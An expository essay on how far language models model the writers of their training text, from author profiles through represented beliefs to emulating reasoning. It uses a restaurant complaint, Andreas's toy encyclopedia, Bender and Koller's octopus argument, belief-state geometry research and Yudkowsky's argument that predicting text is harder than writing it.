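# Grades of writer modeling in language models: from author metadata to emulating reasoning

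## Three senses of modeling a writer, and what would show each

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. It learns mostly from text written by people, and what people write depends on who they are, what they believe and want, and how they reason. A language model can therefore be said to model the writer in at least three senses. It may track what kind of person is writing, represent what that person believes and wants to achieve, or carry out the person's reasoning, including the mistakes. A result that establishes the first may not establish the third.

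In what follows, the writer is the person or process that produced a text, and the predictor is the system that assigns the probabilities.

### Prediction and its loss

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that a predictor is formally just a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, written here as p(next | text). Training adjusts the predictor's internal numbers to lower its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so the loss is one bit if the predictor gave the true token a probability of 1/2, and three bits if it gave 1/8. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, so overconfidence raises it as much as ignorance does, and often more.

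Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn a text into next-token probabilities in a single run, called a forward pass, through a fixed stack of layers. At every position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, its activations, and each layer reads from that list and adds to it. Attention components mainly move information between positions and feed-forward blocks mainly transform it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. The network makes one pass for each token it generates, and the fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning fits into each pass.

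A network with only this training is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on dialogues and reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. The base model gives clearer evidence about writer modeling because it was trained only to predict text that people wrote. An assistant may fail to reproduce a writer's error because its developers rewarded it for being right.

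A language model's training target does not tell us what mechanism it uses to meet that target. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating such curves, which the log loss could not have revealed. Knowing that a model was trained to predict a writer's next token therefore doesn't establish that it has no model of the writer, or that it thinks as the writer does.

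### What a fact about the writer is worth

Let z stand for some fact about the writer, such as their age, or their opinion of a restaurant. The predictor has only the text, but probability theory connects the two:

p(next | text) = Σ_z p(z | text) · p(next | text, z)

The first factor is the posterior, the probability of each value of z given the text so far. The second is the probability that a writer of that kind would continue with this token. The prediction is the average of the second, weighted by the first. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) write out the identity in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* for texts whose hidden fact is the grammar that generated them. Xie and Liang (2021) had argued earlier, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, that a language model must infer a hidden document-level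 concept to produce coherent next tokens.

Knowing z as well as the text can lower the smallest achievable expected log loss from H(next | text), the entropy of the next token given the text, to H(next | text, z). The difference is the conditional mutual information I(next; z | text). *From Association to Decision Value* (2026) gives this derivation for a goal and the action that follows it. Suppose that at some point in a letter half of all writers would continue with "refund" and half with "apology", and that z determines which. The best prediction from the text alone gives each word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of one bit. With z the loss is zero, so knowing z reduces it by one bit. If both kinds of writer would continue with the same word, knowing z would not reduce the loss at all. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) proves that log loss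 is the only loss, up to a constant factor, for which the measured benefit of extra information never rises when someone merely processes the data to be predicted, for instance by lumping several outcomes together.

It is easy to read too much into this result, because mutual information measures only what the text has not yet revealed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a way for developers to see the effect in real training, which is to put a document's web address in front of it and count the loss over only the document's own tokens. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label and found that the full address lowered perplexity (which rises and falls with log loss) from the beginning of training, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. A likely reason is that a few lines of a document already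 reveal its topic.

The identity also holds for any correct set of probabilities, however a machine arrives at them. An impossibly large lookup table would satisfy it without containing anything that represented z. Higuchi and colleagues give a more realistic example, showing that networks with almost equal loss can carry quite different amounts of information about the source. They generated artificial texts from 32 grammars, which differed in five two-way choices. They trained some networks with labels for those choices in front of half the texts, and others with no labels. Supplying the labels at test time lowered the loss substantially, as the formula requires. Without labels at test time, the average losses of the two kinds of network were within 0.0005 of each other at every position the researchers measured. Yet after five tokens, the researchers could read the grammar from the activations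 of the networks trained without labels, while their readings from networks trained with three or five labels were close to chance.

### Three grades and an unfinished complaint

Take a letter to a restaurant that stops halfway through a sentence:

"We have eaten with you every Friday for nine years and I am disgusted. Last month you charged us £34 for dishes at £19 and £15, which make £24. Last night you did it again. The dishes were £28, £17 and £26, which make £"

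The restaurant's sums were right. The writer adds each column of digits but never carries. For example, he adds 9 and 5 to get 14, writes down the 4 and forgets the ten.

At grade 1, the profile, the predictor tracks facts about the writer or the source, such as genre, age, education, skill or name. Here it would represent that an angry regular customer is writing a letter of complaint. That helps it predict the tone, whether the nine years of loyalty will come up again, and perhaps whether the arithmetic will contain a slip, but it does little to help it predict the next number.

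At grade 2, the predictor represents what the writer believes and wants, and its predictions depend on this. The writer thinks the restaurant has overcharged him twice, and he wants his money back. The next number should therefore be lower than last night's £71 bill, and a demand for the difference should follow. Many numbers below £71 would still fit these beliefs and goals.

At grade 3, emulation, the predictor's computation has steps that correspond to the writer's own reasoning, including its gaps and errors. The predictor adds 8, 7 and 6 to get 21, keeps the 1, drops the 20, adds 2, 1 and 2 to get 5, and puts nearly all its probability on 51.

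The grades describe the computation behind a particular prediction, so one predictor could emulate this man's addition while relying only on a profile when he turns to the service. The grades don't measure accuracy, since a good grade 2 prediction will often be more accurate than a clumsy emulation.

The predictor could also reach 51 by adding the three prices correctly to get 71, then subtracting the 20 that this writer habitually loses. This is independent solving, in which the predictor works out the answer in its own way and adjusts it to the writer. The output is the same as with emulation, but only the independent solver has to compute the correct total before it can produce the wrong one.

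Philosophers have debated a similar distinction in how people understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) contrasts two accounts. On the theory-theory, I predict my chess opponent's move by applying general knowledge about minds. On the simulation theory, I imagine having her beliefs and goals and use my own decision-making to work out what I would do. Grade 2 can rely on the first method, while grade 3 requires something like the second. The entry also describes an invented character, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, who forms a visual image of a banana from detailed knowledge about vision, without using her visual system. On the view that simulating means reusing the mechanism that produced the original, her image is not a simulation, however closely it resembles the original.

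The parallel has a limit. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry described simulation as solving the problem ourselves, with adjustments for evident differences such as skill. That is reasonable between two people, because their minds work in much the same way. But a network may add numbers by a method that no person uses, and if it solves the problem that way and then adjusts for such differences, it falls short of grade 3.

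### Writers, narrators and characters

A text may also describe minds other than the writer's. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a base model completed a short story. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. They argue that a predictor has to model the beliefs and desires of Linda, David and the story's implicit author to continue the story. Their beliefs differ because the author knows from the start that David wants the job, while Linda does not. Andreas likewise distinguishes the agent who produced a text from the agents it mentions.

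Suppose the restaurant letter comes from a comic novel. The man who cannot carry digits is then a character, and perhaps the chapter's narrator, but the writer is a novelist who can add and chose 51 on purpose. A predictor might accurately represent the character's false belief without representing what the novelist was trying to do. An experiment on what Linda believes is therefore evidence about the modeling of characters, and a further argument is needed to extend it to the writer.

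### Reading a profile out of the activations

Researchers usually test for grade 1 with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant, and turns the result into a guess. To test whether a predictor tracks that a complainant is a regular, researchers could run letters from regulars and first-time visitors through it, train the probe on the activations from some of the letters, and score it on the rest.

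A probe may score highly just by detecting wording. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations record which word is present, and particular words tend to belong to particular categories. Similarly, a probe for regular customers could rely on the phrase "every Friday". To control for wording, an experiment should use letters that don't give the answer away in a stock phrase, test the probe on letters about a different subject from the training letters, and compare it with a classifier given only word counts.

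*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further checks. One is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, because such a network retains a surprising amount of readable information. Another is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which retrains the probe on shuffled labels and subtracts that score from the original. If a probe scores 88% on the real labels and 80% on the shuffled ones, its accuracy is mostly evidence that it can memorize. But Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Authorship is a property of the whole document, so the evidence for grade 1 has to depend mostly on the controls for wording.

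Even a clean probing result shows only that the information is present. Researchers train the probe after the network, on a task of their own, and the procedure doesn't involve the network's predictions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats probing as a test of whether the activations carry information that the network could use, which leaves open whether the network does use it. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Ravichander and colleagues, whose work Belinkov summarizes, trained models on data in which some property never varied and so could not help with the task, and found that a probe could still learn to recover it.

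### Changing a belief and watching the predictions

Grade 2 requires by definition that the model's predictions depend on its representation of the writer, so a probe alone cannot establish it. Andreas makes two claims that serve well as a test. The first is that the predictor infers approximate, partial representations of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. The second is that these representations causally affect its predictions.

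Steering tests the second claim. Researchers average a network's activations over texts that have some property, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the network runs. They then check whether the output changes as expected. In a related method, they delete the direction that a probe has found and check whether the network performs worse. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance proves little, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

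An early experiment, which Andreas recounts, passed both halves of the test. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit's activation predicted whether a rating was favorable with 92% accuracy, and when the researchers held that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment. Andreas interprets the unit as representing the reviewer's intention to express an attitude. This is the right kind of evidence for grade 2, but a weak example of it, because an attitude toward a product is hard to distinguish from a set of pleasant or unpleasant words.

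A stricter test is to look for effects that a change in word choice alone could not produce. If researchers shift the complaint-writer's belief from "they overcharged me" to "the bill was correct", the next number should rise to match the bill and the demand for money should disappear. The nine years of Fridays should stay, and so should any anger that had another cause. If steering only makes the word "refund" less frequent, the researchers have found something other than the belief. But Barez and colleagues report that a steering direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another, and that an intervention can disturb several things at once or produce the right behavior by an unintended path. They accept steering as evidence of causal influence only, which is enough for grade 2 but not for grade 3.

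### Matching the steps

Claims of grade 3 most easily go wrong when they rest on matching output, as the dispute over Centaur shows. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by people in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted human choices better than specialized models of the individual tasks. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring human-like processing from this success an "ascription fallacy", since many different internal organizations can produce the same mapping from input to output. They also found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit to human behavior on a standard laboratory task about learning from rewards, with no special training on the task and only a retrieved description of its structure.

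Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a network like this could fit almost any regular data, including data from imaginary people whose memories become more available over time. A theory of human memory would rule such people out. This objection means that the good fit is not evidence for a shared process, but the process could still be present. Only examining the network's internals could show that it is absent.

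For the restaurant letter, we would have to check the predictor's activations for the writer's intermediate steps, errors and gaps in knowledge. If the predictor emulates the writer, its activations should contain a units column total of 21 and a tens column total of 5, and changing the units total should change the last digit of the answer but not the tens digit. If the correct total, 71, appears before the predictor produces 51, and suppressing the 71 prevents it from producing 51, then the predictor was solving the problem independently.

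A model's errors can be informative even if we see only its outputs, provided they fall in the right places. This writer forgets to carry, so the model should have him add £36 and £27 to get £53, but add £21 and £34 correctly, because that sum needs no carrying. A predictor that has learned only that he is bad at sums will make him wrong on both. Even a perfect pattern of errors doesn't rule out that the model solves each sum correctly and then adjusts the answer, since it could learn when to subtract ten.

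Suppose the restaurant adds a Friday surcharge that the writer has never noticed. Information about the surcharge may well be somewhere in the network, but it should not affect an emulation of his sum.

All of this assumes that someone knows the writer's steps. The complaint is an easy case because its author follows a simple rule, which his one finished sum already suggests. Most writers leave only the text and no record of how they arrived at it, so there is nothing to compare the predictor's steps with.

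## The octopus argument and a toy encyclopedia with three kinds of author

A predictor trained only on text never observes what any writer believed or wanted. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it therefore cannot learn to infer a writer's intentions, however much text it reads. Andreas replies that the text carries enough information for a predictor to infer some of these intentions, and illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia whose authors disagree about the facts.

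### An octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. The intent may be to inform someone, ask for something or socialize. It always concerns something outside language, which may be an imaginary world. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

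In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in her friend's place.

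Small talk goes well, since it only has to be coherent. Then the woman sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across coconuts or rope. He may have noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that her friend usually answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. If she is satisfied, it is because she has read a meaning into his reply. Finally, an angry bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, but the octopus has no idea what she is asking for.

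The argument assumes that a learner can't connect words with intents from text alone, without independent signs of what the speaker intended. Bender and Koller offer two simpler cases. In one, a model reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model receives English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They concede that some Java code contains unit tests, which pair an input with the output the program should return. A learner equipped to recognize these tests would have partial access to meaning.

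The octopus has a grade 1 model of the woman's friend, because he knows the friend's habits and stock replies. According to the argument, he has no grade 2 model, because he cannot tell what either islander wants or believes about bears, and no grade 3 model, because the friend's reasoning about a weapon would draw on knowledge of sticks and bears that the octopus lacks. Yet Bender and Koller grant that whatever he has learned reflects the islanders' intents. Andreas disagrees with them mainly about how much a learner can infer from that reflection.

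Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, they expected simple arithmetic to be beyond any model trained purely on text. The essay reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen then tried their prompts on the newer GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The prediction about arithmetic was therefore wrong, but the essay argues that Bender and Koller meant the scenarios to illustrate what the octopus's input lacks, and that passing one of them would not settle whether the octopus understands.

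### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas begins with how texts come about. He uses the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D, which rank possible future states. The two together lead the agent to form an intention I, and the agent acts on it. If the intention is to convey information to someone, the action is an utterance U. On this model, every text results from three random draws:

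(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

In the restaurant example, the man's belief and desire lead to an intention to persuade the manager, and the letter is his utterance. The training data contain the letter but not his belief, desire or intention.

B, D and I are latent variables, each a possible z in the earlier formula for prediction. The predictor does not observe them, but they constrain the rest of the document, so estimating them improves its predictions. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins with the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a predictor has to estimate what else a writer who believes this would believe, even though the belief about rutabagas is presumably false and rare in the training data.

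Andreas makes two claims about the language models of 2022, labeled C1 and C2, which served earlier as a test for grade 2. C1 is that the models sometimes infer partial representations of an agent's state, whether the agent wrote the text or only appears in it. C2 is that these representations affect what the models write.

Andreas does not claim that the models are human-like in general, or that a model as a whole believes anything. A network trained on authors who contradict one another has no single set of beliefs. He also does not argue for grade 3. He notes that standard planning algorithms often search through branching possibilities for as long as the problem requires, and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot in general reproduce that search. A model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps, but those steps take up space that could have held information about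 the agent.

### Three kinds of author

The encyclopedia describes a small universe through propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, A, and B-type authors believe a different set, B. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two conflict. Each type makes up a third of the authors. Each article has one author, who lists propositions chosen at random from those they believe, and nothing in the article identifies the author.

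Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a hidden state, here a list of 512 numbers. Of the articles the trained network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. The network had therefore learned more than each proposition's overall frequency in the encyclopedia, since drawing propositions by that frequency would almost always have produced articles that mixed the two sets.

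As evidence for C1, Andreas trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token, and it identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. To test C2, he set the network's initial hidden state to the average state from A-type articles. The network then generated A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

### What five propositions reveal

With some added assumptions, we can calculate how well an ideal predictor would do. Suppose that A and B each contain ten propositions and share none, that authors choose uniformly and may repeat themselves, and that each proposition is one token. (Andreas specifies only that the two sets differ.) An A-type author then writes any particular A-proposition with probability 1/10, an O-type author with probability 1/20, and a B-type author with probability 0.

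The first A-proposition therefore rules out a B-type author. The odds of A-type against O-type start out even, and each A-proposition doubles them. After n A-propositions and nothing else,

P(A-type) = (1/10)ⁿ / [(1/10)ⁿ + (1/20)ⁿ] = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1).

The table also gives the probability that the next proposition comes from A, and how many bits lower a predictor's expected log loss on that proposition would be if it were given the author's type.

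| A-propositions so far | P(A-type) | P(next is from A) | Bits saved by knowing the type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 17/18 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 65/66 | 0.08 |

After three propositions, the author has a 1/9 probability of being O-type, and an O-type author takes the next proposition from B half the time. The next proposition therefore has a 1/18 probability of coming from B, which leaves 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the set. A predictor given the author's type would have no uncertainty about the set for an A-type author and one bit for an O-type author, an average of 0.11 bits. The figure for three propositions is the difference, 0.20 bits. Uncertainty about which of the ten propositions in the set comes next is the same for both predictors, so it doesn't affect the difference.

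Knowing the author's type becomes less useful as the article goes on, because the propositions so far already give evidence of it. If a B-proposition appears after a run of A-propositions, the author must be an O-type, so being told the type adds no information.

We can also calculate the probe's maximum accuracy. After five propositions, the best guess is A-type if all five came from A, B-type if all five came from B, and O-type otherwise. This guess is wrong only when an O-type author takes all five from the same set, which has probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. O-types write a third of the articles, so the error rate is 1/48 and the maximum accuracy is 47/48, or 97.9%. Andreas's probe scored 98%, so on these assumptions the hidden state retained practically everything the first five propositions reveal about the author's type.

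The O-type samples in the test of C2 are not surprising either, because a run of A-propositions never completely rules out an O-type author. They could also have come from imperfect training, or from averaging many hidden states into one that the network would not normally reach.

### A belief set that is also a label

In the encyclopedia, a belief set amounts to a label with three possible values. If we described the three types of author as three publishers, each with its own stock of sentences, instead of as holders of different beliefs, the training data and every number above would stay the same. The experiment shows that a network can infer a hidden fact about the author and use it in its predictions, but not whether that fact is a profile (grade 1) or a set of beliefs (grade 2).

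The toy encyclopedia's authors also have no goals. They list what they believe, so the example doesn't use the desires and intentions in Andreas's general model. He acknowledges that real authors write to achieve something and that their beliefs are too complicated to represent as lists of propositions.

The experiment might separate the two grades if each author could accept or reject 20 propositions independently, which allows more than a million combinations. We could then test the network on combinations absent from training. A network that had learned a label for each familiar type of author would do badly, while one that represented the individual beliefs could do well. We could also add authors who believe A but want to mislead their readers, so they write B-propositions. To predict how such an author would continue if he decided to be honest, the network would have to represent what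 he believes separately from what he has written.

Besides the sentiment neuron, Andreas cites experiments that come closer to beliefs and goals. For goals, he cites work by Lin and colleagues on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt revealed any answers, so the model must have had information that it used for some supposed authors and not for others. It may have represented the professor's goal, or it may have learned that text attributed to professors tends to be more accurate, which would be a profile.

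### Belief states in transformers

In the encyclopedia, an ideal predictor's probabilities for A-type, B-type and O-type start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and move to (8/9, 0, 1/9) after three A-propositions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call a set of probabilities like this a belief state. The name is misleading in a discussion of writers, because it refers to the predictor's uncertainty about the source of the text, not the writer's beliefs. An A-type author believes every proposition in A throughout the text, while the predictor's estimate of who is writing changes.

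Shai and colleagues used hidden Markov models as sources. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. One simple example produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. If an observer who doesn't know where the cycle stands sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. If another 1 follows, the observer can be sure that the first was the fixed one and the second was random, so the next digit must be 0. In general, the observer updates the belief state η after seeing a token x by

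η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Here η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each pair of states, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Their first experiment used a source with three hidden states. Each belief state is therefore a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64 activations at each position to the ideal belief states. The map reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of the data they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled the belief states among the texts, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

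For this source, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the transformer might have represented only those probabilities. The researchers therefore tried a source in which many different belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The encyclopedia has this property too. All 20 propositions are equally likely at the start of an article, and again once it contains one A-proposition and one B-proposition, although by then the author is certainly an O-type. If an A-proposition comes next, the chance of another A-proposition after it is 5/6 if the article has just started and 1/2 if it already contains one of each.

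On this source, the distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between ideal belief states much better than they matched the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.95 against 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match). The information was spread over several layers and could not be read from any one of them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) shows that to predict the next token as well as possible, a predictor needs to retain only what affects that token's probabilities, so the transformer in this experiment kept more than it needed for that one token.

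*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends this work by interpreting the attention components as moving information within the triangle to build the belief state. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) extend it to collections in which each text comes from one of many sources, as in the encyclopedia. They suggest that a predictor reading ordinary text gradually narrows down the text's language, genre, author and attitude.

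How quickly a predictor can identify a source depends on how the sources differ. In the encyclopedia, each further A-proposition roughly halves the probability that the author is O-type. Riechers and colleagues also studied sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own bias. With very many possible biases, the predictor's average excess uncertainty after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so halving it takes twice as many flips. If real writers differ by degrees, as the coins do, a predictor would need far more than five sentences to tell them apart.

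Shai and colleagues studied only small transformers that they had trained on the source's own output, and they did not test whether the transformer used the belief states it represented. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six publicly available language models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one, the predictions generally shifted toward what the new belief state implied. However, a belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, and changing those alone might have produced the shift. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects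 later predictions.

The closest counterpart to the octopus's cable is an experiment in *Beliefs in feedback* by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026). They trained transformers on the combined output of two simple machines that respond to each other. The network kept a separate estimate of each machine's hidden state, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing the estimate for one machine had about 98% of the intended effect on the network's predictions, although this did not work for every pair of machines.

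Separate estimates also need fewer dimensions than a joint one. If each machine has three hidden states and one of the machines has two possible outputs, separate estimates need at most 7 dimensions and a joint estimate up to 17. But Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding two separate estimates in a network therefore doesn't show that the sources have beliefs or goals.

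A belief state can include an estimate of the writer's beliefs only if those beliefs are among the hidden states of the source. In these experiments, the hidden states were things like a position in a cycle. The experiments make it more plausible that language models infer hidden facts about a source, but they don't show that models infer a writer's beliefs.

### Replies from the octopus's side

Bender and Koller anticipate the objection that a network's internal representations might be meanings. They accept that these representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but regard similarity as only a weak reflection of meaning. In their view, the representations are not communicative intents, because they wouldn't enable anyone to build a coconut catapult. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) still maintains that the octopus learns only patterns in form.

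The encyclopedia does not refute Bender and Koller's octopus argument. If Andreas had replaced "cats are mammals" with an arbitrary symbol throughout, the LSTM would have performed just as well, so its success is no evidence either way about whether it knows what a cat is. Grade 2 requires less than Bender and Koller do, since a predictor could track which propositions a writer accepts without connecting the words in them to anything in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a related distinction between understanding a language's expressions, which Bender and Koller were asking about, and having internal representations of things in the world.

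Other critics argue that text alone can connect words to things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map language models' representations of words onto vision models' representations accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. If so, the octopus may be closer to identifying a coconut than Bender and Koller supposed, though he would need more than that to know what a particular islander wants to do with it.

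Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put part of the octopus argument on a mathematical footing. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share. The uncertainty that the utterance alone leaves about the meaning is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

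The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and I(M; C | U) is what only the context can resolve. From this they derive a ceiling on the probability p that any decoder recovers the intended meaning from any representation of the utterance, when there are |M| possible meanings:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. No amount of training data raises this ceiling, because it depends only on how people use the language.

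To apply the formula to the encyclopedia, we treat the author's type as the meaning and the first five propositions as the utterance. The propositions leave an average uncertainty of only 0.13 bits about the type, and the formula gives a ceiling of 98.4%, slightly above the best achievable accuracy of 97.9%. The words in the encyclopedia thus carry a lot of information about the meaning. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that positive results like those Andreas collects may come from such cases.

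In their Mandarin experiment, the words provide much less information, because Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear. Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 short lines from television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked the pronoun, and trained decoders to predict it from the activations of six models. The theoretical ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun when it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%, and none of the models did considerably better.

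However, the decoders processed each line on its own. A language model given the whole script would also have the earlier dialogue, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context. They leave the limits in that case to future work.

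## Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text is harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models.) He was responding to a common argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He asked how capable a model would have to be to predict text perfectly.

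We can break the argument into six steps:

1. Training rewards a model for putting high probability on the token the writer actually chose. It gives no credit for an equally sensible token that the writer didn't choose.
2. That choice depends on things the text so far doesn't state, such as what the writer was thinking, a calculation the writer had already done, or what happened in the world.
3. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring these things, including the writer's thoughts.
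4. Some of them are much harder to infer from the text than they were for the writer to produce or observe.
5. Training therefore goes on rewarding improvement after a model has become as capable as the writer.
6. Since this task is different from being a person, and harder, a system that does it well probably won't think the way people do.

Step 3, the claim that training rewards inferring the writer's thoughts, requires grade 2, because the model would have to represent those thoughts and use them to predict the text. Step 5, the claim that the task isn't limited to human ability, doesn't require any grade, since a model could improve by learning more about disease or arithmetic without learning more about writers. Step 6, the claim about how such a system would think, counts against grade 3.

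### Products of primes and hashed text

Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list could choose the primes and multiply them. A predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, and no known method does that quickly for very large numbers.

A page of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, poses the same problem. A hash function turns a text into a random-looking string, and cryptographers design it so that anyone can compute the string but nobody can work back to the text. The writer started with the plaintext, but the predictor has to recover it from the hash. If the page gave the plaintext first, the predictor could compute the hash just as the writer did.

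Producing a believable pair of hash and plaintext is much easier than predicting a particular pair. Yudkowsky makes this contrast using generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could pass that test by choosing a plaintext, hashing it and printing the hash first. A commenter on the essay argued that log loss would train a language model out of this trick. Suppose each character of a hash is equally likely to be any of 16 symbols. A predictor that gives each symbol a probability of 1/16 loses four bits per character. A predictor that picks one plaintext in advance and puts 90% on each symbol of its hash loses about 6.8 bits per character on average, because it has almost certainly picked the wrong plaintext. Training therefore penalizes a model for following the writer's procedure of choosing a text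 and hashing it, and the trained model instead prints a random string followed by an unrelated text.

These examples show that the task is hard, but not that a network could learn to do it. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which should lower the loss, and getting slightly closer to reversing a good hash function doesn't lower it. *Quick Thoughts on Language Models* (2023) argues more generally that the examples show the limit on performance is far above human level, but that it is unclear whether larger versions of current models would come anywhere near it. Another commenter offered readers a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, and then asked whether the offer had made them any smarter.

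### Predicting "mongo"

Yudkowsky's main example of predicting a writer's thoughts is someone who makes up random words and says, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. He doesn't claim that the GPTs of 2023 could do this. If we treat "mongo" as a single token, the mind's loss on it is 2.3 bits, compared with 15.6 bits if it had spread the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

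A network has limited capacity, and because training averages the loss over all the text, saving 13 bits on a rare word helps very little. If such a word appears once in a billion tokens, predicting it this well lowers the average by 13 billionths of a bit. Saving a tenth of a bit on every "the", roughly one English word in twenty, lowers it by several hundred thousand times as much. The critic who made the P ≠ NP offer called this a question of cognitive economy and expected a bounded mind to spend very little effort on a list of random words.

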